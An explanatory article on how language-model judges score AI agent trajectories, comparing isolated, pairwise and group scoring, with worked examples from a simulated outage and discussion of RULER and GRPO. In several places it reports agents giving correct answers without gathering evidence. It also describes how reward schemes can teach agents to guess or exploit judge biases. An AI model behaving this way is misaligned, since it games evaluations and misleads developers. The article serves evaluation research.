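# Scoring AI agent rollouts side by side or one at a time: how language-model judges compare trajectories

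## Agent rollouts, rubrics and two ways to ask for a score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It writes a message or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so developers often run the same task several times and then need a way to tell which runs are better. For some tasks, a simple test is enough. For many others, developers use a second language model as a judge. The judge can read one run alone and score it, or it can read several runs of the same task together and score them against each other.

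### What a trajectory contains, and what the answer leaves out

A trajectory, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every message, tool call and tool result, and the final answer. If several agents worked on the task, it also includes the messages between them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

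Suppose a company's payments server stops responding, and three agents share the job of finding out why. A planner decides what to look into, a solver calls the tools and proposes a cause, and a verifier checks the proposal before the team reports it. The true cause is a full disk. The team attempts the diagnosis three times, and every attempt ends with the same sentence: "The disk on the payments server is full."

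- Rollout A: the planner suggests looking at storage. The solver calls no tools and answers that the disk is full, since full disks are a common cause of outages. The verifier approves.
- Rollout B: the solver pulls the log of the wrong server, notices that the host name doesn't match, and pulls the right one. It finds a line reporting that no disk space remains and quotes it. The verifier compares the line with the diagnosis and approves.
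- Rollout C: the solver finds the same log line at once. The planner then orders a disk check that the solver has already run, the verifier runs it again, and the solver rereads the log before the team answers.

The three rollouts tie if they are scored only on the final answer, but few engineers would want to treat them as equal. A reached the right answer by luck, and the same habit will produce a wrong diagnosis in some later outage.

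Real agents often do this. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, recorded 754 faults in two cloud applications and let eleven models investigate them with diagnostic tools. They checked whether each diagnosis was right and, separately, whether the agent had collected the evidence needed to support it. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. It was right in 68% of cases on each, so about 49% and 43% of its correct diagnoses, respectively, rested on incomplete evidence. In one run, an agent correctly blamed a slowdown on an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, which contained a three-second pause. Some real agents also behave like Rollout C. On one application, 45% of the tool calls made by the small model Qwen3-8B exactly repeated an earlier call.

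Wang and colleagues audited 100 of the correct but incomplete runs by hand. In 73% the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing its source, and in 22% it had guessed between explanations that its evidence could not distinguish. In the remaining 5% the agent had good evidence of a kind the benchmark's designers had not anticipated.

The pattern holds outside cloud diagnosis, but its size depends heavily on how strict the criteria are. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents had fixed a software bug well enough to pass the tests. It classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent succeeded despite blind retries, missing verification or similar disorder. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) studied customer-service agents and disqualified any success that contained even one violation, such as misstating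 the company's policy or inventing a price. Between 27% and 78% of successes failed that standard, depending on the model and the domain. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of one model's 58 customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores. But one of the violations it counts is writing text to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which happened in 128 of that model's 140 runs. Few customers would mind that, so 83% is a poor estimate of how many runs had problems that matter.

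Anthropic's engineers often prefer to grade what an agent produces rather than the path it took. They warn that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the tests' designers never thought of. This is a good argument against holding a run to a fixed list of steps, but a weaker one against checking whether the steps support the answer. Graders can check that without prescribing a route. For example, Wang and colleagues give credit for any set of tool results that establishes the required facts, and Sahoo and colleagues build the reference for each bug from several different runs that fixed it.

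### What the judge has to answer

A rubric is the set of written criteria that the judge receives, and each criterion is an axis. A rubric for the outage might have four axes. Correctness is whether the diagnosis is right. Evidence use is whether the team's claims are based on what its tools and sources returned. Recovery is whether the agents noticed and corrected an error or a tool failure. Coordination quality is how well they divided the work, handed it over, checked it and avoided needless steps.

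B and C clearly beat A on evidence use. Recovery is harder to score because only B made a visible mistake. Even this small rubric doesn't specify whether C, which had nothing to correct, should get full marks for recovery or no mark at all. If the rubric's writer doesn't settle this, the judge will have to decide when it scores C.

With the rubric in place, there are two basic ways to ask for a score: one rollout at a time, or side by side. Side-by-side judging comes in a version for exactly two rollouts and a version for a whole group (several rollouts of the same task). In the outage, the requests might run like this:

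- Isolated score: "Here is one attempt to diagnose an outage. Score it from 0 to 1 on each axis."
- Pairwise comparison: "Here are two attempts at the same diagnosis. On each axis, which is better, or do they tie?"
- Group scoring: "Here are three attempts at the same diagnosis. Score each of them from 0 to 1 on each axis, judging them against one another."

The developer sends the isolated request three times, once per rollout, and no request mentions the other attempts. Pairwise comparison also takes three prompts here (A with B, A with C, B with C), but the number of pairs grows as $n(n-1)/2$, so ten rollouts need 45 prompts. Group scoring puts all the rollouts in one long prompt.

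Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, use the terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise for judging one, two or many texts at a time. They also distinguish a pairwise judge that names a winner from one that reads both texts and gives each a score. Scores from side-by-side judging can look just like scores given to each candidate in isolation, so the two are easy to confuse.

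Real prompts follow these patterns fairly closely. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge reads a single trajectory and returns TRUE or FALSE for whether the agent completed the task. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, also scores each trajectory in isolation, but the judge goes through the whole trajectory once for every rubric item, and the score is a weighted sum of the results. The pairwise prompt in *ARBOR* (2026) contains two trajectories of a search agent and one criterion, with a description of what high-scoring and low-scoring responses look like, and the judge returns a win, a tie or a loss. In *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026), the judge scores a group of anonymous search trajectories from 0 to 2 on five axes, including whether the answer rests on the retrieved text and whether the agent stopped searching at the right time, and then ranks them all.

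Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental quantities, have long favored comparison. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a method for scaling things like the seriousness of crimes. Instead of asking people to rate each crime, he asked which of two was worse and worked out the distances between crimes from how often people chose one over the other. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave a simpler model, in which each item $i$ has a positive strength $\pi_i$ and beats item $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. One can estimate the strengths from a record of wins and losses. But multiplying every strength by ten changes none of the probabilities, so wins and losses alone can show that B is better than A but not whether B is any good. Researchers also developed these methods for human judges and fairly simple items, so one has to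 test whether their advantages carry over to a language model reading three long logs.

### Trace, rubric and comparison are separate choices

Anyone who sets up a judge must decide whether it reads only the final answer or the whole trajectory (the trace), whether it gets a rubric, and whether it sees one rollout or several at once. These choices can be combined in any way, but people who argue for side-by-side judging tend to conflate them.

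Koenigstein (2026) observes that final answers hide how a run went. In *AgensFlow*, a framework that learns how to route work among agents, Koenigstein proposes comparing rollouts side by side under an explicit rubric instead of asking for isolated scores, on the grounds that this makes the judge more sensitive to coordination, recovery and evidence use. However, showing the judge the trajectory would address the problem with final answers, and a judge that scores rollouts one at a time can also read a trajectory and use a rubric. If a group judge with traces and a rubric outperforms an isolated judge with neither, the improvement may come entirely from the traces and the rubric rather than from comparison.

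In the outage example, the three final answers are identical, so comparing them side by side doesn't help a judge. But a judge can see from rollout A's trajectory alone that the team never called a tool.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much the trace and the instructions matter when the judge sees one rollout at a time. Mohammadi copied correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk, planted one fault in each copy, and had a small model (14 billion parameters) judge the results. Some of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged, such as paying a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When the same model read every step and was told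 to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

Mohammadi then varied the trace and the instructions independently. When the judge read every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged the reply-preserving faults 69 percentage points more often than their clean originals. When it was told to check each step, the gap was 100 points. So the judge needed the trace, and instructions to check each step helped further. The experiment used one simulated support desk and one small model, so the sizes of these effects probably won't transfer. Still, the judge went from being unable to tell these faults from their clean originals to separating them perfectly, without seeing a second rollout.

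Existing judges occupy quite different positions on the three choices:

| Judge | What it reads | Criteria | Rollouts per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mohammadi, reply-only version | request and final reply | written procedure and list of fault types | one |
| *AJ-Bench* | trajectory | general guidelines | one |
| *MyPCBench* | all actions and screenshots | one rubric item per call | one |
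| Wang, Zhang and Choi, pairwise ranking | two texts, no agent trace | overall preference | two |
| *ARBOR* | trajectories | one criterion | two |
| *Reading is not Reasoning* | trajectories | five axes | several |

Contrasting the top row with the bottom row would reveal very little about the effect of side-by-side scoring, because the two judges also differ in what they read and what they look for. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends grading traces because black-box evaluation gives less insight into why an agent succeeded or failed. That reason for using traces applies equally to a judge that reads one rollout at a time.

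### What people use the scores for

The simplest use is choosing the best of several runs. If the company lets its agents diagnose the outage three times and acts on one diagnosis, a correct ranking is enough to choose which rollout to trust. But the company can't tell from a ranking whether all three are bad, because some rollout comes first in any group.

Developers also use judges to compare whole systems, and considering process can change which system wins. Cao and colleagues found that Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on 68% of their retail tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 61%. When they counted only successes without violations, the rates fell to 16% for Mistral and 27% for Kimi. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked eight models by process quality instead of pass rate, some moved by as many as five places.

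Scores matter most in training, because the agent learns to do more of whatever earned a high score. Suppose a developer rewards a correct diagnosis and subtracts a little for every tool call. Rollout A then earns the highest reward of the three, and training teaches the team to guess. *PRO-Step* (2026) measures this risk for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It trains the model on pairs of runs, pushing it towards the preferred run in each pair. When only the outcome decided which run to prefer, 19.8% of the preferred runs succeeded but had flaws along the way. Scoring the intermediate steps cut this to 10.7%.

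Side-by-side judging is appealing for training methods that work on groups of rollouts. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), for example, rewards each rollout by how it compares with the rest of its group, and RULER can supply such rewards by scoring the group together. An isolated judge can also supply them by scoring each rollout separately, with the training code then subtracting the group's average from each score.

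The question about side-by-side judging is therefore fairly narrow. If a judge already reads the whole trajectory and has a good rubric, does it judge coordination, recovery and evidence use more accurately when A, B and C share a prompt than when it reads each one alone? If so, how much of that gain remains after accounting for the errors that comparison can introduce, such as favouring whichever rollout comes first?

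## How a judge scores one rollout alone

A judge scoring one rollout alone receives the task, the record of that rollout, and a rubric. It returns either a single number or a list of verdicts that ordinary code turns into a number.

### From a trace to a number

In the simplest version, the judge gives one overall score. It might read rollout B from the payments outage and return 0.85. The judge has to decide on its own how much to deduct for the detour to the wrong server, and a reader can't tell from the score how it decided.

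Itemised scoring moves that choice to the developer, who splits the rubric into separate questions and gives each a weight. For the outage, the items and a sensible judge's verdicts might be:

| Item | Weight | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diagnosis names the full disk | 0.4 | pass | pass | pass |
| A tool result supports the diagnosis | 0.3 | fail | pass | pass |
| The verifier checks the diagnosis against a tool result | 0.2 | fail | pass | pass |
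| No agent repeats a step that the team has already done | 0.1 | pass | pass | fail |
| Score | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If item $j$ has weight $w_j$ and verdict $s_j$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the score is $\sum_j w_j s_j / \sum_j w_j$.

*MyPCBench* scores its agents this way, with 3 to 13 items per task. At one call per item, testing a model on all 184 tasks takes 1,191 calls, each with up to 100 screenshots. Putting all of a task's items in one call would reduce this to 184 calls, but the verdicts would then all depend on the same reading of the run, and the order of the items might affect them too.

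The weighted score gives partial credit, so it can be high even when an agent often fails to finish the job. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81.8% of the available credit on *MyPCBench* but passed every item on only 55.4% of tasks.

Some questions need a finer scale than pass or fail. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which values an agent favours when two conflict, and its judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2. The rubric describes the observable behaviour that earns each score, so the judge doesn't have to decide what counts as "partly satisfied". The code multiplies each score by its item's weight, adds up the results, and divides by the highest possible total.

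An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVidBench*, also use a scale from 0 to 2, for agents that answer questions about videos. Their judge scores five axes:

- whether the agent understood the question
- whether it found the necessary evidence
- whether it reported that evidence accurately
- whether it searched enough of the video
- whether its answer follows from what it found

The average, divided by two, gives a score between 0 and 1.

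In the outage table, rollout A gets 0.1 for not repeating any steps, even though its team took no steps at all. An and colleagues faced a similar problem, because searching the whole video matters for a counting question but not for a question that one moment can answer. They decide in advance which questions need a full search and leave the search axis out of the average for the rest. The same approach would settle how to score rollout C on recovery.

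### How accurate are isolated judges?

An and colleagues tested whether confident writing could earn a high score from their judge. For 50 questions, they wrote synthetic runs that asserted the correct answer with plausible reasoning but contained no tool calls or observations, much like rollout A. These averaged 0.096, while their agent's genuine runs on the same questions averaged 0.758, and the two sets of scores didn't overlap. They also took genuine runs and deleted everything that supported one required piece of evidence. The score fell by 0.41, and in 73% of cases the judge downgraded exactly the piece that was missing.

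The judge had substantial help, because the prompt listed the evidence each question required, based on notes by people who had solved it. An and colleagues also concede that the judge couldn't reliably detect a fabricated run if its writer knew the answer and invented all the required evidence.

Without seeing the answer key, the same judge gave runs that reached the right answer an average score of 0.922 and the others 0.456. That gap is almost half the scale, but a developer comparing several attempts by one agent often needs to detect much smaller differences.

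Judges agree closely with people when the rubric items are specific. Dong and colleagues had three psychologists score 100 trajectories with the same rubrics as their judge, and the judge matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Its most common error was to give 2 where the humans gave 1. The psychologists were instructed to choose the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, which would produce this pattern if the judge was more lenient about ambiguity. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, reports 95.7% agreement on rubric criteria and a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

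The results are worse in *PAST-Bench* (2026), where a judge scored open-ended work by personal agents. The judge came within 0.25 of the average human score on 68.8% of 48 samples. The two human scorers came that close to each other on 97.9%, so vagueness in the task can't explain most of the judge's disagreement with them.

### What an absolute score allows

An isolated score doesn't depend on which other rollouts are in the group. If B scores 0.9, adding a better fourth rollout won't lower that score. Two equally good rollouts can get the same score, and three bad ones can all get low scores. The company in the outage example could therefore set a threshold, such as calling an engineer instead of acting on any diagnosis that scores below 0.8. It could also track the average score from month to month, or find the kinds of outage that its agents handle worst.

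These comparisons only work if the judge, its prompt and the strictness of the rubric stay the same. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used three judge models to score the same outputs. Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source, while GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. With a threshold of 0.85, the average output would pass only with Mistral-Large-3. Rescoring an output with the same judge gave a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the measure, while the standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221. A developer who changes judges therefore needs to rescore the old rollouts before comparing them with new ones.

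Each task in *MyPCBench* has its own rubric, so a rollout that scores 0.8 on a rubric with easy items may be worse than one that scores 0.6 on a demanding rubric. Scoring each rollout alone makes it possible to compare results across tasks, but the rubrics must be equally strict for the comparison to be fair.

### Why the scores bunch together

Isolated scores are often least useful when the rollouts are all fairly good. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports, tasks with no single correct answer. They report that as training proceeds, the scores within a group come to fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1.

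Some of the similarity in scores is legitimate, because training makes an agent's attempts more alike and similar attempts should get similar scores. But the scoring method can make scores even more similar. A rubric may have no items left that a good rollout would fail, and a judge that turns 1s into 2s pushes mediocre rollouts to the top of the scale. Judges also tend to reuse a few round numbers. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, so the score contributes nothing to their ranking.

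Bunching wouldn't matter much if the scores were exact, because a gap of 0.01 would still show which rollout was better. The trouble comes from noise. Zhang and colleagues model the observed score $\hat R(\tau)$ of a rollout $\tau$ as

$$\hat R(\tau) = R^*(\tau) + \epsilon,$$

where $R^*(\tau)$ is the rollout's true quality and $\epsilon$ is the judge's error. They scored a group of rollouts once to measure the spread between them, then scored each rollout repeatedly to see how much its own score moved. The noise was about as large as the spread. This is worse than it sounds, because the spread in a single round of scores already contains noise. If the errors are independent of quality, the observed variance is the true variance plus the noise variance, so most of the apparent differences in that group were probably noise. GRPO can then magnify them when it rescales the scores within a group.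 Zhang and colleagues responded by replacing isolated scores with pairwise tournaments.

We can't generalise much from this result because it covers only one query, and because the isolated judge scored only the final answers and so may have missed real differences between the runs.

Other measurements suggest that the problem is real but varies a lot. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) collected 50 repeated scores for responses to 29 questions and attributed 44.7% of the variance to the judge's randomness. A single score had a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, while competing responses differed by 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. The remaining 55.3% of the variance was between questions, which doesn't help rank two answers to the same question.

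Two biology benchmarks compared disagreement between judges with variation between attempts. In *scBench-Long* (2026), four judge models' scores for the same trajectory had an average standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, against 6.3 points across separate attempts at the same task. The corresponding figures in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) were 5.3 and 8.7 points. The figures for disagreement between judges probably overstate the noise for a developer who always uses one judge, because they include stable differences in strictness between the four models.

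Verdicts on specific items are much more consistent across repeated runs. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had one judge evaluate each of ten trajectories ten times, and its item verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of the same judge differed on 3.29% of 941 decisions, about as often as either run differed from a human.

Even that error rate can reorder rollouts with close scores. If verdicts flipped independently, running the judge again on a six-item rubric would change at least one verdict on about 18% of rollouts. With equal weights, each flip would move the score by 0.17. In *Loupe* (2026), a judge scored each step of 1,000 video-generation trajectories three times, and the scores stayed within a range of 0.1 on 93.6% of steps. That much variation matters little if good and bad steps are 0.5 apart, but it could reverse their order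 if they are 0.03 apart.

### How much could a shared call help?

Suppose that B is truly better than C by 0.03. Each score contains two kinds of error. One is drift in the judge's standard: in one call it may treat a repeated disk check as careful verification, and in the next as waste. The other, called item noise here, is a separate error for each rollout, such as overlooking a line in its log. Let the drift $d$ have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the item noise $e$ a standard deviation of 0.03, so that

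$$\hat R = R^* + d + e.$$

The total noise in one score is then $\sqrt{0.04^2+0.03^2}=0.05$. This is within the range that *MÖVE* measured for repeated scoring by one judge, although *MÖVE* didn't score agent trajectories. The split between drift and item noise is invented for the example.

If the judge scores B and C in separate calls, each score gets its own drift. The difference between the scores has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of

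$$\sqrt{2(0.04^2+0.03^2)} \approx 0.071.$$

The isolated judge puts B first, which is the correct order, whenever this difference is positive. With normally distributed errors, that happens with probability $\Phi(0.03/0.071) \approx 0.66$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now suppose one call scores both rollouts by the same standard. The drift shifts both scores equally and cancels out of their difference, which then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.03^2} \approx 0.042$. The probability of the correct order rises to $\Phi(0.03/0.042) \approx 0.76$.

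This calculation assumes that errors are normal and independent, that there is no rounding or ceiling, and that drift affects both rollouts in a joint call equally. Its most doubtful assumption is that a joint call adds no errors of its own. If reading two long traces at once raised the item noise from 0.03 to 0.05, the joint judge would be back at 66%.

The gain from side-by-side judging also depends on how much the judge's standard drifts between calls. A judge that always scores 0.1 too high can still order rollouts correctly, even in separate calls, because every score is raised equally. Only changes in the standard from call to call distort the order, and a rubric that says exactly what earns each score leaves less room for them. If this model of the judge is right, side-by-side judging should help more with vague rubrics than with specific ones.

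Another way to deal with drift is to have the judge score each rollout in three separate calls and average the results. The probability of the correct order is then about 77%, slightly higher than with one joint call, but this takes six trace readings instead of two. A fair test of side-by-side judging should therefore allow both methods the same number of readings.

### Breaking ties without a second rollout

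One way to reduce ties is to write more specific items. "The evidence supports the diagnosis" could become separate questions about whether the team read the right server's log, quoted the relevant line accurately, and ruled out other causes. Two rollouts that both passed the broad item may then get different scores.

More items also average out some of the noise. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) works this out for items whose errors are independent and have the same variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the weighted score is

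$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_j w_j)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

With equal weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of items. The four outage items have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so they count as about 3.3 equally weighted items. The independence assumption is strong when the judge answers every item in one call, because drift in its standard can affect all the answers together. Separate calls for each item, as in *MyPCBench*, should come closer to satisfying it.

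Repeated calls can also break ties. A rollout scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 averages 0.83, which separates it from one scored 0.8 three times. For pass/fail items, a majority vote removes occasional slips, as averaging does for scores. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) judges each subgoal of an agent's task separately and takes a majority vote. Its results agree with human raters at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. Neither averaging nor voting removes an error that the judge makes every time.

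Another remedy takes less computation because it uses probabilities that the judge has already produced. Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, including each possible score. Evaluators usually keep only the most likely score. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 9, the judge gives rollout B a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 9, and rollout C a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 7. It would print 8 for both. But the probability-weighted average is 8.4 for B and 7.6 for C, so it preserves a preference for B that the printed scores lose.

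Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this on two collections of chatbot responses in which the preferred response was known. They compared the average with the most likely judgment for four judge models, with and without written reasoning, in isolated and pairwise judging. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored responses in isolation and without written reasoning, the average raised its accuracy on one collection from 84.0% to 88.0%. It also raised the accuracy of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

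Ties explain nearly all of this improvement. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie earned half a point. The average score picked the better response in 72% of those pairs. Gaining 22 percentage points on 17% of the pairs adds about 4 points overall, which is the improvement that Wang, Zhang and Choi observed.

Asking for finer scores worked less well. When the scale went from 9 levels to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. When the average score was rounded to the nearest level instead, the finer scale cut ties from 16% to 3%. The average therefore reflected finer preferences that the single most likely score missed.

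Averaging helped less when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's isolated scores on that collection was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the judge has argued for a particular score, it puts most of the probability there, so the average barely differs from the most likely score. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with averaging was 79.3% without written reasoning and 72.7% with it.

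It's unclear how well this carries over to agents. The tests used chat responses and fairly old judge models, and a judge that has to check a long trace step by step probably needs the reasoning. In that case, averaging the scores from several calls would be safer, because the reasoning in each call can lead to a different score.

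## How RULER scores a group of rollouts, and what training does with the scores

RULER (Relative Universal LLM-Elicited Rewards) is a group judge for training agents. The company OpenPipe released it in July 2025 as part of ART (Agent Reinforcement Trainer), an open-source training library. Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning usually have to write a reward function, code that measures how well each run went. Writing one is hard for many tasks, so RULER replaces it with a language-model judge.

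### From a group of rollouts to a set of rewards

According to the documentation for OpenPipe's *RULER*, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same scenario several times.
2. RULER removes any opening that the rollouts share, such as identical system messages, so that the judge reads it only once.
3. RULER sends all the rollouts to the judge, together with a default rubric or one that the developer has written.
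4. The judge writes a short explanation for each rollout and scores it from 0 to 1 on how well it achieved its goal.
5. The training code uses these scores directly as rewards.

OpenPipe illustrates this with three attempts at a joke about computers. The first is a pun about computers crashing parties, the second is a weaker pun, and the third is a fact about the color of the sky instead of a joke. The judge scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

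None of the three explanations mentions another attempt. For example, the judge calls the second joke relevant but simple, which it could have written after reading that joke alone. It also writes each explanation and score in turn, so it scores the first attempt before writing anything about the second. A reasoning model may well compare the attempts before it starts its answer, but putting them in one prompt doesn't guarantee that a judge will compare them.

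Group scoring uses about as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as isolated scoring. Suppose eight rollouts share an opening of 2,000 tokens and each continues for another 10,000. RULER's judge reads 82,000 tokens in one prompt, while an isolated judge reads 96,000 across eight prompts because each prompt repeats the opening. However, RULER's judge has to distinguish eight similar logs in the same prompt.

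OpenPipe recommends groups of 4 to 8 rollouts and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge, but it also recommends increasing the group size if the rankings are inconsistent. A larger group gives training a steadier average to compare scores against, but it also gives the judge a harder reading task. It's unclear which effect matters more for long agent traces.

A developer can replace the default rubric with a few lines of text. OpenPipe's example favors concise answers, penalizes emojis and rewards cited sources. A judge that scores mainly on whether the goal was met might rate the three outage rollouts almost equally, but a rubric that asks for a supporting tool result should separate A from the other two. RULER still returns only one score per rollout, so the developer has to read the judge's explanations to see how much of a difference came from evidence use and how much from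 coordination.

### What the launch results show

In *Show HN*, a launch post on the forum Hacker News, OpenPipe co-founder kcorbitt reported results on four production tasks. Small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER and GRPO beat the best prompted frontier model on all four, and on three they also beat models trained with hand-written rewards. OpenPipe's documentation describes the margin over hand-written rewards as slight. Weights & Biases' *RULER* page, which advertises the method as part of a hosted training service, claims only that RULER matched or exceeded hand-written rewards on three of the four tasks.

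The first of these results is mostly evidence that training on a task helps, since the Qwen models had been trained on the tasks and the frontier models had only a prompt. One commenter on the launch post asked why OpenAI's o3 did so much worse than Qwen on the customer-support task. Perhaps that task depended on conventions that o3's prompt didn't explain, in which case training with almost any sensible reward might have produced a model that beat o3.

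The comparison with hand-written rewards is more informative because both sets of models were trained. But RULER also uses a capable language model that can detect things the reward's programmer never considered, and the same model might have done just as well scoring one rollout at a time.

OpenPipe's launch comparisons are with prompted models and hand-written rewards, so they don't isolate the effect of judging side by side. To measure that effect, OpenPipe would need to train a third set of models with the same judge and rubric, but with each rollout scored on its own. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) and *MatrixReward* (2026) both include this kind of control for pairwise judging, training models on individual scores as well as on the results of pairwise comparisons.

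Outside OpenPipe, *ProActor* (2026), which trains agents to schedule tasks proactively, uses a modified version of RULER with its own rules for judging proactiveness. This suggests that RULER is practical enough for other teams to adopt, but it is weak evidence of RULER's accuracy. A reader of the launch post asked whether OpenPipe did anything about the order in which the judge reads the rollouts, and kcorbitt replied that it did not.

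### How GRPO turns scores into advantages

RULER's scores pass through one more calculation before they affect the agent. PPO, an older training method, uses a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces whatever does better than predicted. GRPO does without the second model and uses the average of the group as its baseline. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives the usual formula for the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

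$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the model's probability of producing a rollout's text if the rollout's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

The table applies the formula to five groups of three rollouts:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
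| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.327 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.016 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.14, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.016 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.356 | +0.84, +0.56, −1.40 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.356 | +1.40, −0.56, −0.84 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. The sample version, which divides by $G-1$, gives +1.00, 0 and −1.00 in the first three rows.)

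The first three groups get identical advantages, even though the differences in the second group are a twentieth as large as in the first and every rollout in the third is bad. Adding the same number to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. GRPO therefore discards the level of the scores and their overall spread, but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

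Ranking alone doesn't determine the advantages in GRPO. The groups in the last two rows of the table have the same ranking, but the middle rollout gets a positive advantage in one and a negative advantage in the other. OpenPipe is therefore wrong that "only the relative rankings matter", though it's right that absolute values don't.

Suppose these are scores for the outage, with B first, C second and A last. If the judge considers C's repeated disk checks a minor inefficiency and gives C 0.8, training reinforces C. If the judge considers them a serious waste and gives C 0.2, training discourages C along with A, even though C found the evidence and A guessed. So a rubric for RULER needs to make clear how much each fault matters, as well as which rollout is better.

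OpenPipe's statement is exactly true only for groups of two, where the better rollout gets +1 and the worse gets −1 whatever their scores, unless they tie. In larger groups, discarding the gaps between scores changes training. *GOPO* (2026) trained models on the order of the rewards alone and found that their validation rewards stayed above those of GRPO-trained models throughout training. If GRPO already used only the order, the two methods should have given similar results.

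GRPO already removes any constant bias when it subtracts the group average, so a shared prompt can help only with errors that vary within a group, such as drift between calls. This limit applies to kcorbitt's claim in the launch post that RULER avoids the calibration problems of most language-model judges.

Every token the agent wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. If B scores highest, training reinforces its recovery from the wrong server, but also the message that requested the wrong server's log. The judge may have explained which step was good and which was bad, but the training code uses only the score. Over many groups, the mistake should become less common, because rollouts that go straight to the right server will tend to score higher. This takes more data than correcting the faulty step directly, and it depends on the judge consistently scoring a run without the mistake above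 one that recovers from it.

### Ties and near ties

If every rollout in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group and the work of generating and judging the rollouts is wasted. The formula would otherwise divide zero by zero in this case, so implementations such as the one in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) add a small constant to the standard deviation.

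*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this problem by the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal and the share of pairs within a group that tie. In its example, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The rewards aren't all equal, but 15 of the 28 pairs (53.6%) tie. GRPO gives each of the six tied responses an advantage of +0.47, while the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. The agent learns mainly to avoid the worst response and learns nothing about which of the six was best.

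Near ties cause the opposite problem. If seven of eight rollouts score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest the formula allows in a group of eight, and the others get −0.38. The small constant does little to prevent this if it is much smaller than the spread of the scores. With a constant of 0.0001, scores of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 still give advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

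How much this matters depends on what caused the 0.01. If it's random noise, it will favor different rollouts each time, and the effects will mostly cancel over many groups, though they will slow training. If the judge has a slight but consistent preference for longer reports, training will favor longer reports in group after group. GRPO can turn a bias too small to notice in the raw scores into a strong training signal whenever the rollouts are otherwise equal.

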